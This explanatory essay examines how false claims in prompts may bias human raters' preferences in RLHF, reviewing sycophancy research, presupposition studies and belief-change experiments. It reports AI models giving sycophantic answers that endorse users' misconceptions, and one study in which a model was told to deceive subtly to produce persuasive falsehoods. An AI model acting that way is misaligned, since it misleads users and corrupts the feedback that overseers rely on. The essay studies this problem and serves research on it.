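# How factual claims in prompts affect human ratings of AI model outputs

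## How a claim in a prompt can reach a rater's judgment

Companies that build AI chatbots pay people, called raters, to judge what the chatbots write. A rater reads a prompt (the message a user sent) and two or more responses to it, then records which response is best. These records, called preference data, help train later versions of the chatbot through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) traces this method back to economics, philosophy and optimal control.

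Prompts often contain factual claims, some of them false. A user may write that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and ask what it looks like from there. One response might say that nobody can see it from the Moon, while another describes the view. A rater who picks the description may believe the claim, or may know it is false and have another reason for the choice, but the recorded choice is the same in both cases. Experimenters have given raters this kind of choice, using common misconceptions.

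### From a choice to a reward

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model that follows instructions. The company hired about 40 contractors. For each prompt, a contractor scored four to nine responses on a scale of 1 to 7 and then ranked them. Ranking nine responses produces 36 pairwise comparisons. Other projects show raters two responses at a time and ask how strongly they prefer one. Lambert notes in *Preference Data* that developers train only on which response the rater preferred, even when the rater answered on an eight-point scale.

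The developers then train a reward model, which predicts from preference data which response raters would prefer. It gives every response a single number, r. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects the numbers to the choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The formula's prediction depends only on the gap between the two rewards. Suppose response A corrects the user about the Great Wall and has a reward of 2, while response B describes the view from the Moon and has a reward of 1. The gap is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that about 73 of 100 raters will choose A. Training adjusts the rewards until these predictions fit the raters' actual choices. If 23 of those 73 raters believe the false claim and choose B instead, the split becomes 50 to 50, the best-fitting gap is zero, and the reward model scores the correction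 and the error as equally good. The data don't show whether those 23 raters believed the claim or just preferred B's prose.

That information is lost because everything is reduced to one number. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert lists what the number has to reflect: helpfulness, honesty, tone, length, the rater's culture, and whatever the framing of the comparison nudged the rater towards. A claim in the prompt is part of that framing.

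In practice, the developers would seldom see a 50 to 50 split, because Ouyang and colleagues saved money by having a single contractor label most comparisons. A mistaken choice therefore usually had no second opinion to mark it as doubtful. When contractors did label the same comparisons, they agreed about 73% of the time. A response that repeats a false claim can also win because, as Lambert points out, the winning response is only better than the alternatives shown. If both responses accept the false claim and describe the view from the Moon, even a well-informed rater has to choose one of them or call a tie.

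Reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot to give responses that the reward model scores highly, so a rater's error can affect the chatbot's behaviour.

### How much laboratories still use human ratings

Lambert, describing the field as of 2026, writes that the balance between human and AI-generated preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that no open model comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. Many newer teams skip human raters and use AI feedback or ready-made reward models, but the larger developers still use human raters. Anthropic says in the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that it engages crowd workers for "preference selection", among other tasks, but gives no amounts.

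The share of training that rests on such choices has probably fallen. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, describe the 2022 recipe as one pipeline with a reward model in the middle. By 2025 some recipes centred on reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics, and several 2026 recipes train many specialist models and merge them into one. A program can't so easily check whether a reply handled a user's confusion well, so human judgment (or an AI imitation of it) is probably still used there.

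The use of human comparisons to evaluate finished models has grown. Lambert reports that Arena, a public site where visitors compare two models' responses, reached about $100 million in annualized revenue within roughly eight months of starting to sell evaluations to companies.

### Stated claims and presuppositions

The Great Wall claim can appear in a prompt in two forms:

- Stated: "The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. What does it look like from there?"
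- Presupposed: "What does the Great Wall of China look like from the Moon?"

Both prompts call for the same correction. The longer prompt states the claim in its own sentence, where a rater can stop and dispute it. The shorter prompt contains a presupposition, a claim that a question takes for granted without stating it. If the claim is false, the question has no direct answer, and the right reply is to say so.

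False presuppositions are common when people ask about things they don't understand. *CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022) examined about 8,400 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and found false presuppositions in roughly 25% of them. Some are fairly obvious, as when one user asked how power plants store current, which they don't do. Others are harder to notice because they are part of an assumed causal link. A user who asked how anything ever moves, if every action has an equal and opposite reaction, had assumed that both forces act on the same object.

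The way Yu and colleagues collected their labels suggests that false presuppositions are hard to spot unaided. They showed annotators each question together with the forum's most upvoted comment, often written by someone who knew the field, and brought in a third annotator when two disagreed. A person rating chatbot responses has no such comment to rely on, unless one of the responses supplies the correction.

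Users also press some claims harder than others. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, wrote each claim into prompts at five increasing strengths: a neutral question, a tentative belief, a flat assumption, a request for an article that supports the claim, and a demand for one. They wrote the prompts to test AI models, but the same five levels would also work for testing raters.

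### An early report, from InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues, who developed InstructGPT, had already seen that chatbots go along with false premises. They asked their model, "Why is it important to eat socks after meditating?" The model's response was that there was no clear answer but that many theories existed, including that eating a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. The researchers suspected that the training data held few prompts with false premises, so the model had not learned to deal with them. They expected that deliberately collecting such prompts would greatly reduce the problem.

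This explanation blames the choice of prompts, not the raters. The same paper does blame the labelling for a different failing, the model's habit of hedging on simple questions, because raters were instructed to reward epistemic humility. The socks example gives some support for leaving the raters out, since GPT-3, which had no training on ratings, also accepted the premise. But the example is hand-picked, and nobody had set GPT-3 up to answer questions.

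I would not, however, clear the ratings entirely.

Raters labelling the training data were instructed to put helpfulness above truthfulness, and this order changed only for the final evaluations. Under the evaluation instructions, a good output for the question "Why did Hillary Clinton go to jail?" refutes the false premise. A rater following the training instructions could reasonably have ranked a smooth answer above a correction. The paper has no test that distinguishes between the two explanations.

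Raters still see responses of this kind. Sathyanathan and colleagues tested models available in December 2025 on prompts built from about 13,000 claims. The models that reason step by step before answering failed to challenge between 26% and 42% of false presuppositions.

### Four routes from a claim to a rating

Suppose a rater prefers the response that describes the Great Wall as seen from the Moon. The claim in the prompt could have led to that choice in at least four ways.

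A rater may come to believe a claim because the prompt takes it for granted. Linguists call this accommodation, where a hearer who is unsure accepts what the speaker assumes and the conversation goes on. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß, 2025) gives the example of someone who hears about the age of the king of France, isn't sure whether France has a king, and may conclude that it does. If the claim is false, the resulting label is contaminated, meaning that it records a mistaken factual belief as if it were a preference. A rater who already held the belief produces the same contamination, but the prompt did not cause it.

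A rater may also know that the claim is false but accept it for the sake of the task. Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to infer what the user wanted and to judge whether the output helped. A rater who thinks the job is to grade answers to the question as asked will consider a correction irrelevant. This rater makes the right factual judgment (is the claim true?) but still favors the false answer in the value judgment (which response is better, given the facts?).

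Some raters may think a response should agree with the user. Contradicting people threatens what sociologists call their face, the good image of themselves they try to maintain around others. Lachenmaier and colleagues cite studies in which speakers from various cultures avoided open contradiction, and one in which people took the same care with robots. A paid rater judging someone else's conversation may feel this only slightly, but a rater who wrote the prompt should feel it more, since the response is correcting them. Lambert lists whether the writer of a prompt should also label the responses as an open question, inspired by the AI researcher John Schulman. Separating the two jobs is harder for conversations of several turns, because someone has to carry them on in real time.

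Finally, the rater may not notice the claim at all. Presuppositions are easy to miss because a speaker presents them as background that everyone shares. A rater who knows that the Great Wall is not visible from the Moon could still overlook a prompt's presupposition that it is, and compare the two responses for clarity.

The remedy depends on how the claim affected the rater's judgment. Supplying the facts helps a rater who believes the claim but does little for one who already knows it is false. An instruction to reward corrections helps when raters accept the claim for the sake of the task or defer to the user, but a rater who believes the claim will see nothing to correct. Marking the claim in the prompt might be enough for a rater who overlooked it.

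### When accepting the claim is right

A response can be right to accept a false claim in a prompt. If the user wants a short story in which an astronaut picks out the Great Wall from the Moon, a response that stops to correct the claim is worse than one that tells the story. The same goes for a hypothetical ("Suppose the Wall were visible from the Moon. How wide would it have to be?"). The InstructGPT evaluation instructions allow this kind of invention. For example, a model asked to write an email to Socrates may make up the context.

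A prompt may also state facts about the user's own life. When a user writes that her sister is allergic to peanuts, neither the model nor the rater can check, so a useful answer takes her word for it. But a single sentence can combine a personal fact with a claim that can be checked. "My doctor says antibiotics cure flu" reports something about the user's life, which a response should generally accept, and repeats a medical claim, which it should correct.

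Responses to requests for persuasive writing are harder to classify. Sathyanathan and colleagues count a response as inaccurate whenever it fails to disagree with a false claim, even if the prompt demanded an article supporting that claim. When prompts made this demand, reasoning models failed to challenge 37% to 70% of false claims. Some raters would call these responses failures, and others would say the model did as it was told. An experiment on raters should therefore use only plain questions, or at least analyse the writing requests separately.

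### An experiment that would isolate the effect

To find out what the claim itself does, one would hold the two responses fixed and change only the prompt. For the Great Wall the three versions could be:

- Asserted: "The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. What would an astronaut there see when looking towards China?"
- Denied: "The Great Wall of China is not visible from the Moon. What would an astronaut there see when looking towards China?"
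- Left out: "What would an astronaut on the Moon see when looking towards China?"

Response A mentions cloud, land and sea, and adds that no building is visible, including the Great Wall. Response B mentions the same things but adds that the Wall is visible as a thin line. Both fit all three prompts. A reply that opened with "Actually, you're mistaken" would not, because it would look absurd under the prompt that denies the claim. The question also must not presuppose the claim. If it were "What does the Wall look like from there?", the claim would remain even after the opening sentence was deleted.

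Each rater sees one version, assigned at random. Suppose 73% choose A when the prompt leaves the claim out and 50% choose A when the prompt asserts it. Since the responses are the same in both versions, the assertion accounts for the difference, apart from chance. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, it reduces the reward gap from 1 to 0. The version that denies the claim shows whether a true statement in the prompt can push raters toward A. The design should also include items with true claims, because raters who simply side with the prompt will do so whether it is right or wrong.

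The experimenters also need to know how likely each rater thought the claim was to be true before seeing the response, and preferably before seeing the prompt. Otherwise, they cannot distinguish a rater whom the prompt persuaded from one who already thought the Wall was visible and would tend to choose B under all three prompts. Asking just before the rating would reveal what the experiment is testing, so they should ask days earlier, among unrelated questions.

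Lachenmaier and colleagues made the same distinction between having knowledge and using it when they tested AI models. They took 38 policy claims on which German parties had declared their positions, asked the models directly whether a party held a given position, and then asked loaded questions that presupposed the opposite. A model that answers the direct question correctly but goes along with the loaded one has the knowledge and fails to use it. A study could test raters in the same way, by asking them the direct question and then having them choose between responses to the loaded one instead of answering it themselves.

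Asking raters a few questions after the rating would help distinguish the routes. A rater who doubted the claim beforehand and now affirms it has come to believe it. A rater who chose B but still calls the claim false either accepted it for the task, deferred to the user or didn't notice it. Asking whether the prompt mentioned the Wall can help identify raters who didn't notice the claim. To separate deference from acceptance, the experimenters could attribute the claim to a website that the user has no stake in. Raters who chose B to spare the user's feelings would then have less reason to choose it, but those who were grading the answer on the prompt's own terms would have about as much reason as before.

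## Raters choosing between correcting and endorsing a misconception

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) investigated why AI assistants so often give sycophantic responses, which agree with the user at the expense of truth. They suspected that human ratings were part of the cause. They analysed 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected earlier, and they also had raters choose between corrections and endorsements of common misconceptions. For the misconception experiment, they built most of the materials needed to isolate the prompt's effect on ratings, but every prompt they showed to raters asserted a false claim.

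### The misconception experiment

The researchers assembled 266 false statements. About 75 came from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular falsehoods, and about 50 from *Maintenance Phase*, a podcast that debunks claims about health and diet. GPT-4 generated the rest, and one of the researchers checked those using web searches and GPT-4. Every prompt had the same form. It gave one of the statements as an opinion, such as "I think that the sun is yellow when viewed from space", and then asked what the model thought.

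The researchers asked Claude 2, then Anthropic's current model, whether each statement was true, and used the probability it gave to "true" to sort the statements into eight difficulty levels of about 33 each. The easiest level includes "climate change is a hoax" and "money is the only form of wealth". The hardest includes the claims that Georgia grows the most peaches in the United States and that waking a sleepwalker is dangerous.

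A version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful wrote both responses. For the correction, the researchers asked it for a paragraph refuting the statement. For the sycophantic response, they told it to deceive people subtly, using any technique it liked. They generated 4,096 sycophantic responses and kept the one a reward model scored highest. They don't describe selecting the corrections this way. In the example about the sun, the sycophantic response claims that NASA's cameras have filters that make a yellow sun look white, while the correction explains that the Earth's atmosphere changes the sun's apparent colour by scattering blue light.

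Crowdworkers who had passed two rounds of screening then read the prompt and both responses and chose the better one. They were told not to look anything up and got almost no other instructions. The researchers wanted to see how well people can supervise a model in fields where they are not experts. Five crowdworkers judged each pair, which gave 1,330 comparisons.

The crowdworkers tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as difficulty rose. The final paper shows the rates for each level only in a chart. An earlier version of *Towards Understanding* (2023) reports that at the hardest level, the average crowdworker preferred the sycophantic response in over 35% of cases. Taking the majority vote of the five crowdworkers improved the results, though the researchers don't state by how much.

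A majority vote helps less when raters make mistakes on the same items. Suppose each of five raters has an independent 35% chance of choosing the sycophantic response on every item. The majority will then choose it about 24% of the time. If the chance is instead 60% on half of the items and 10% on the other half, the average is still 35%, but the majority also chooses the sycophantic response about 35% of the time, so voting gives almost no improvement. Popular misconceptions are likely to be closer to the second case. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) adds that raters who work under the same conditions may develop the same biases, which checks based on agreement between raters won't remove.

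### The reward model on the same items

Sharma and colleagues also scored the responses with the reward model used to train Claude 2. That reward model was trained on human judgments of helpfulness and AI judgments of harmlessness. It scored the sycophantic response higher than a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right," for 95% of the misconceptions. The sycophantic response usually scored lower than a correction that explained the facts, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored higher 45% of the time.

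The 95% figure is more striking but less informative, because it comes from comparing a polished paragraph with a single sentence that gives no reasons. A rater who knew the facts might also find that sentence unhelpful. The 45% figure is harder to explain away, although the sycophantic responses had an advantage here too. Another reward model had selected each of them from thousands, and it probably rewarded many of the same features.

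The researchers then tested the reward model in best-of-N selection, where a model writes N responses to a prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. They took 4,096 responses to each misconception from a model prompted to be sycophantic. At the hardest level, about 75% of the responses picked by the Claude 2 reward model were still sycophantic. A perfect judge, which always picks a truthful response when there is one, would have picked a sycophantic response about 25% of the time, because about a quarter of the hardest misconceptions had no truthful response among the 4,096. The reward model therefore picked a truthful response for only about a third of the hardest misconceptions that had one.

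That is a severe test, since a truthful response had to outscore the best of many deceptive ones. Selection did reduce sycophancy compared with the unselected responses. The reduction was somewhat larger when the researchers added a short dialogue before the prompt in which the user asked for factual accuracy regardless of their own beliefs.

Results on other tasks were mixed. With up to 32 responses from a model that had not been told to deceive, best-of-N selection reduced two kinds of sycophancy: adjusting an answer to fit the user's guess, and agreeing with a user who names the wrong author of a poem. During the reinforcement learning of Claude 2, however, agreeing with the wrong author became more common, as did feedback slanted towards the user's opinion of a text. Some sycophancy was present before the reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must also have contributed.

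### What the misconception experiment leaves open

Every crowdworker saw the two responses under a prompt that included the misconception. The 35% therefore includes both people influenced by the user's claim and people who would have chosen the same response anyway, because they already believed the claim or because the deceptive paragraph convinced them. Sharma and colleagues describe the experiment more modestly, as testing whether independent crowdworkers can tell convincing arguments for the truth from convincing arguments for falsehoods.

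The missing control would have been easy to add. The model wrote both the correcting and the endorsing paragraphs from the misconception alone, without the user's message, so most of them would also fit a neutral question such as "What colour is the sun when viewed from space?" In the same paper, the researchers used this kind of control for AI assistants but not for raters. They asked five assistants questions with and without a user's tentative guess, and found that a wrong guess lowered accuracy by up to 27%.

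The 35% is also a poor guide to how often raters err in ordinary preference data. Few responses in that data come from a model instructed to deceive, and almost none are the best of 4,096. Raters who are allowed to search the web should also do better than these crowdworkers. I read the figure as how often skilled deception can mislead people who have only their own knowledge to rely on.

The researchers measured difficulty by Claude 2's confidence, not by the crowdworkers' knowledge, so the rise in sycophantic choices with difficulty doesn't necessarily mean that people made them more often when they knew less. Claude 2 gave 76% of the statements a probability of less than 1% of being true, so about six of the eight levels differ only in how far below 1% they fall. The researchers defend the measure by pointing out that crowdworkers did worse at the higher levels. That is some evidence for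 it, but the same pattern could have other causes.

Raters' choices may partly reflect the quality of the corrections. Claude 1.3 may have written weaker refutations of the misconceptions that its successor, Claude 2, rated as more plausible. Some of the "misconceptions" may also be true, as the researchers warn. Sorting statements by a model's plausibility ratings will tend to put true ones at the hardest level, which includes "vegan diets can prevent chronic disease" and a claim that junk food has made human diets worse than they used to be. A rater who sided with the user on either of these wouldn't necessarily be misinformed.

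The crowdworkers also had to choose the *better* response, not the true one. Sharma and colleagues nevertheless use "accuracy" to mean how often a crowdworker chose the correction. Someone who recognized that the story about NASA's cameras was false, but chose it because it was better written, would count as inaccurate.

### Agreement in Anthropic's helpfulness data

For the second study, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 random comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a public set of preference data from Anthropic. They asked GPT-4 to compare the two responses in each pair on features such as truthfulness, writing quality, humor, politeness and assertiveness. One question asked which response agreed better with the beliefs and preferences the user had stated, and another asked the same about those the user had implied. The appendix lists 24 questions and the main text counts 23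 features, probably because the researchers merged these two when reporting the results.

They then fitted a formula that predicts the rater's choice from the features:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + αₙφₙ)

The function σ is the same as in the Bradley-Terry formula, but a weighted sum replaces the reward gap. Each φ is +1 if response A has more of the feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they have the same amount. Each α is the weight of that feature, which the researchers estimated from the raters' choices. They initially assumed that every feature was as likely to put raters off as to attract them, and that most weights were close to zero.

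If two responses differ in only one feature, the response with that feature has a σ(α) chance of winning, where α is the feature's weight. The largest effects raised this chance from 50% to about 56%, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.24. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was among the strongest features. It stayed near the top when the researchers left out a sixth of the data at a time, or one of the other features, although assertiveness ranked higher in some of these checks. The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in comparisons not used to fit it, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

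Raters favored responses that matched the user's beliefs and, separately, responses that were truthful. When the user is wrong, the sycophantic response gets +1 for matching and −1 for truthfulness, so its chance of winning is σ(α_match − α_truth), other things being equal, where σ is the logistic function and each α is the weight on that feature. If the weights were equal, raters would split evenly. The earlier version of the paper suggested that a response matching the user's stated beliefs might beat a truthful one. The final version drops that suggestion and reports only that raters rewarded both matching and truthfulness.

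The final version's caution is justified, because the formula gives agreement with the user the same weight whether the user is right or wrong. Agreeing with a user who says that Paris is the capital of France is correct, and such cases help determine the weight along with the misconceptions. The truthfulness labels also depend on GPT-4 recognising false statements. The researchers checked its labels by hand and got similar results from Claude 2, but both models could miss the same errors.

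### When the rater is also the user

The crowdworkers in the misconception experiment judged someone else's conversation, whereas those who produced HH-RLHF judged their own. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) explains that crowdworkers wrote messages to a chatbot, asking for help or discussing any topic they liked. After each message, they chose the more helpful and honest of two responses and continued the conversation from there.

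If the rater wrote the claim, the prompt can't have persuaded them of it. The regression's preference for responses that match the user's beliefs is then a preference for responses that match the rater's own. In the misconception experiment, the claim came from a stranger, so it could have persuaded the crowdworker. Sharma and colleagues expected an outsider's ratings to be more reliable, but they didn't test that by giving the same pairs of responses to people who held the misconception and had written the prompt.

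Anthropic told the HH-RLHF crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" and that they should reward only responses that were both honest and helpful. But it didn't expect them to do much fact-checking, and Bai and colleagues report that they often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work. The crowdworkers' choices agreed with those of Anthropic's own researchers only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The data may also reflect the beliefs of only a few people, since about 20 crowdworkers had produced about 80% of it when Anthropic reviewed its workforce. Anthropic also left out comparisons in which the crowdworker had only the weakest preference, so the data provide little evidence about close calls.

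Studies of chatbot users give some idea of how people react when a response contradicts them. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of novices solving problems with a chatbot's help, describes a participant whose chatbot diagnosed overfitting, a common fault in machine-learning models. The participant rejected the diagnosis because the model had only six features, and later gave the chatbot a low score for reliability, still convinced that it had been wrong. This is a simple case of contamination, in which a user's misconception lowers the rating. It is only one case, though, and other participants reacted the opposite way, taking a chatbot's agreeable tone as a sign that its answers might be unreliable.

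In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. They were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. The participants were not judging factual claims, but their answers suggest that a user can prefer an agreeable chatbot without thinking its advice is any better.

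### Separating valid claims from invalid ones

The regression could not separate agreement with true claims from agreement with false ones. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) later tried to do this in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They used a newer model, Gemini 3 Flash, to judge whether the user's claims were valid and to rate how far each response agreed with them, from 0 (a strong challenge) to 6 (explicit endorsement). They applied this method to HH-RLHF, Community Alignment (a dataset with raters from five countries), and votes from Chatbot Arena, whose visitors write their own prompts. They describe the HH-RLHF raters as playing a simulated user, which doesn't match the account by Bai and colleagues.

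In HH-RLHF, raters preferred the more agreeable response in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment. Much of this agreement was appropriate. In HH-RLHF, for example, the gap was 14.5 points on valid factual claims. When the researchers counted only inappropriate agreement, meaning a failure to challenge a claim that needed correction, the gap shrank to about 2 points in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and to almost nothing in Community Alignment. They conclude that these results weaken the theory that models learn to flatter from ratings.

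I think the small gaps make the raters look better than they were. In more than 80% of pairs, both responses agreed inappropriately or neither did, so raters could not choose between them on that basis. The table below, recalculated from the published percentages, includes only the pairs that differed. The first results column covers pairs in which one response wrongly agreed with the user, and the second covers pairs in which one response wrongly disputed a valid claim.

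| Dataset | Raters choosing the response that wrongly agreed | Raters avoiding the response that wrongly disputed a valid claim |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 58% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 55% | 74% |
| Community Alignment | 50% | 61% |

A rater who always sided with the facts would score 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. The HH-RLHF raters favored responses that agreed with the user, at almost the same rate whether the user was right or wrong. Chatbot Arena voters were much better at rejecting responses that wrongly corrected the user, but when the user was wrong, they too chose the response that agreed slightly more often than not. Community Alignment raters split evenly between agreeing with a mistaken user and correcting them.

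These are still correlations, and raters may have preferred the wrongly agreeing responses for their style or detail. The labels are also unreliable. On the same responses, the main grading model labeled 42.1% as inappropriate agreement, while another model labeled only 30.6% that way. The three models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared agreed moderately at best on this label, with kappa values between 0.39 and 0.52 (kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement).

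There is little data on plain factual errors like the one about the Great Wall. When a prompt made an invalid factual claim, American raters in Community Alignment preferred the more agreeable response in 29.3% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 19.2%. But these figures come from only about 125 choices. Each rater picked one response out of four, which produces three pairs per choice, or 375 in total.

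### The missing direct test

A search found no study that repeats the misconception experiment with responses from newer models. The result of such a study is hard to predict because a better model could write both a more persuasive falsehood and a clearer correction. The search also found no experiment that keeps two responses fixed and changes only the factual claim in the prompt.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) offers a method for the reverse experiment, which keeps the prompt and changes the response. The paper starts with pairs in which neither response shows a given bias and uses a model to rewrite the losing response to add that bias. For sycophancy, the rewrite supports the user's perspective and mirrors their language. If raters switched to the rewritten response, this would show that they like agreement, but not whether the prompt had changed their view of the facts.

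The closest thing to a direct test changed what raters believed about the AI system. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) primed some raters with a "safe" picture of what an AI agent could do, others with an "unsafe" picture, and a third group with neither. Raters with the unsafe priming chose safer behaviour more often than those with the safe priming. The difference was statistically significant but small (p = 0.015, Cliff's delta = 0.31). If one rating were picked at random from each of these two groups, the chance that the one from the unsafe-primed group leaned further towards safety would be 31 percentage points higher than the chance that it leaned less towards safety.

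So information given before a comparison can change which behaviour raters prefer. But that information concerned the agent's abilities, which raters would have good reason to take into account, whereas a user's false claim about the Great Wall gives them no such reason. It is also unclear which of the two primings had the effect, because the unprimed group did not differ significantly from either primed group.

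## Raters' beliefs before and after reading a reply to a false statement

The crowdworkers in the misconception experiment chose between two responses but weren't asked whether they believed the misconception. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) measured belief by having 300 crowdworkers rate how accurate a false statement was, read a chatbot's response to it, and then rate the statement again.

Tests of sycophancy usually give each response a single label for whether it corrects the user. The researchers suspected that a response could count as a correction and still leave its reader believing the false claim.

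### A task about search terms

The statements came from MMMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in several languages. The researchers took fill-in-the-gap questions and inserted a wrong answer. One of their examples asks how often the number of sunspots rises sharply. Choosing the option "one hundred" years produces a false statement, since the cycle lasts about eleven years. The statements the crowdworkers saw are in the study's online repository, not in the paper. At least one AI model had failed to object to each of them when asked directly whether it was true, so the crowdworkers were unlikely to find the answer obvious.

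The researchers recruited 100 speakers each of English, German and Chinese through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They told participants the study was about how well AI responds to people looking for information. Each participant had to imagine being a student preparing for an exam who has asked a chatbot for search terms and resources related to the statement. The student's message doesn't ask whether the statement is true.

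Each crowdworker first saw the statement alone, under the heading "User's statement", and answered two questions: how familiar the topic was, and how accurate the statement was on a five-point scale from "very inaccurate" to "very accurate". They could guess but not look anything up. On the next page, they saw the statement again with the chatbot's response and listed the three best search terms in the response. On the last page, they answered whether the response was clear and whether it was helpful, and rated how accurate the statement seemed now. After five rounds, the researchers told them that every statement had been false.

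Picking search terms disguised the purpose of the study. It also let the researchers check who had read the responses, and they removed people who typed nonsense. The task took about 15 minutes, or three minutes per statement.

### Four kinds of phrase

To sort the responses, the researchers looked for phrases that judged the user's statement. They used four categories:

- Explicit refutation, such as "is false" or "a correction is needed".
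- Indirect pushback, such as "is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification" or "others argue".
- Praise, such as "excellent and insightful".
- Confirmation, such as "validates your finding". Partial agreement, such as "this is a good starting point", also counts.

A fact that contradicts the statement counts as pushback only if some phrase signals the disagreement. If a response to the sunspot statement recommended searching for "11-year solar cycle" without comment, it would contain the right answer but no pushback. The researchers chose this rule because they could not reliably recognise such contradictions in technical subjects, and crowdworkers would presumably struggle too.

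Gemini 3.5 Flash labelled the phrases, and the researchers checked its labels against those of two native speakers per language. It was least reliable on indirect pushback, where its agreement (kappa) with the English and German speakers ranged from 0.55 to 0.69. For the human study, however, the researchers also checked by hand that each response fitted its category.

Each crowdworker saw only one of four kinds of response, assigned at random: explicit refutation, indirect pushback, affirmation followed by indirect pushback, or affirmation alone. Affirmation means praise, confirmation or both. Random assignment would put about 25 people from each language in each group. The researchers left out responses that combined affirmation with explicit refutation because models rarely wrote them.

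### Which responses changed beliefs

Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably lowered ratings of the false statement's accuracy. Indirect pushback did not, whether or not the response affirmed the user first. Among Chinese speakers, explicit refutation had no significant effect, and only responses that affirmed the statement and then pushed back indirectly did. The average changes appear only in a chart, which also shows wide differences among people in the same group.

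English and German speakers rated the statements after reading the response. The table gives the share of their ratings that called a statement somewhat or very inaccurate.

| Kind of response | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect pushback | 28.7% | 28.6% |
| Explicit refutation | 46.7% | 43.8% |

Even after reading a response that refuted the statement in several places, raters still called the statement accurate or took no side in more than half of the ratings.

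These shares don't measure how many people the responses corrected. The 46.7% includes people who doubted the statement from the start, and the researchers don't give the shares from before the response. It also leaves out anyone who moved from "very accurate" to the middle of the scale. Such shifts may be common. In *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (2026), people discussed their most strongly held financial misconception with an AI model, and their belief in it fell towards neutral without turning into disbelief. The change was still there 10 days later.

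The Chinese result is hard to explain. The researchers mention elsewhere in the paper that Chinese speakers tend to communicate more indirectly than English or German speakers, which might make them better at recognizing indirect pushback, but then indirect pushback without affirmation should have worked as well. The Chinese speakers also had more education on average, and they read different statements and responses, with instructions in English. The selection rules may also have mattered, because they limited indirect pushback to two lines in responses that used it alone, but not in responses that also affirmed the user.

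The result for Chinese speakers could also be due to chance. Even if none of the four kinds of response had any effect on them, there would be roughly a 10% chance that at least one would appear to correct them at the usual 95% confidence level. The English and German results deserve more trust because they agree with each other and with what the researchers expected. Even so, the researchers report which kinds of response had a reliable effect, but not whether explicit refutation worked reliably better than indirect pushback.

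### Missed, misread or disbelieved

The researchers' explanation, given in their title, is that a crowdworker scanning for search terms could easily miss the pushback. Responses to requests for search terms averaged about 47 lines, and only two or three contained pushback.

However, every response had to contain its pushback or affirmation within the first fifth, which is about nine lines of an average response. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) tracked people's gaze as they read chatbot responses and found that they pay more attention to the early part than to the rest, so this position should have helped readers notice the corrections. It might help less in ordinary use, since most models that mix affirmation with pushback put the affirmation first.

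The crowdworkers may not have missed the corrections, because the researchers didn't ask them whether the response had disagreed with the statement. Some may have read the correction and trusted their own view more. Others may have taken a hedge literally. If a response calls a statement "an oversimplification", a careful reader could conclude that it is roughly right and rate it "somewhat accurate". That reader has understood the response, and its wording is at fault. An explicit refutation can't be read this way, so people whose views it didn't change must have missed it, disbelieved it or already doubted the statement.

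A third rating would help separate these cases. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) used one in a study where the AI supplied the false claims. Participants rated their belief before the conversation, after it, and again after a second conversation in which a new AI rebutted each false claim. Participants in the search-term study were also told the truth at the end, but they didn't rate their belief again. A sharp drop in belief at that point would suggest that they had missed the earlier correction, while little change would suggest that they had read it and not believed it.

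The explicit and indirect responses also differed in both the bluntness and the amount of pushback. Explicit responses had to contain several refuting phrases and could also include indirect pushback, while indirect responses had at most two lines of pushback. A single blunt sentence might therefore not have done much better than a single hedged one.

Raters are likely to see many of the less effective kinds of response. Across seven models and five languages, the researchers found pushback in 65.3% of responses to requests for search terms or academic papers, and typically less than half of those responses contained any explicit refutation. Of all such responses, 29.4% contained both affirmation and pushback.

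### From belief to preference

The crowdworkers also rated every response for clarity and helpfulness, but the researchers don't report these ratings, which could link belief to preference. If people who went on believing the statement found the response just as helpful as people who changed their minds, that would suggest that correcting a false belief does little to raise a response's rating. If explicit refutation lowered the helpfulness ratings, models trained on such ratings might learn to hedge. For familiarity with the topic, the researchers show only how many people chose each answer, not whether people who knew the topic changed their beliefs more or less than others. They have released the crowdworkers' anonymised answers, so someone else could run both analyses.

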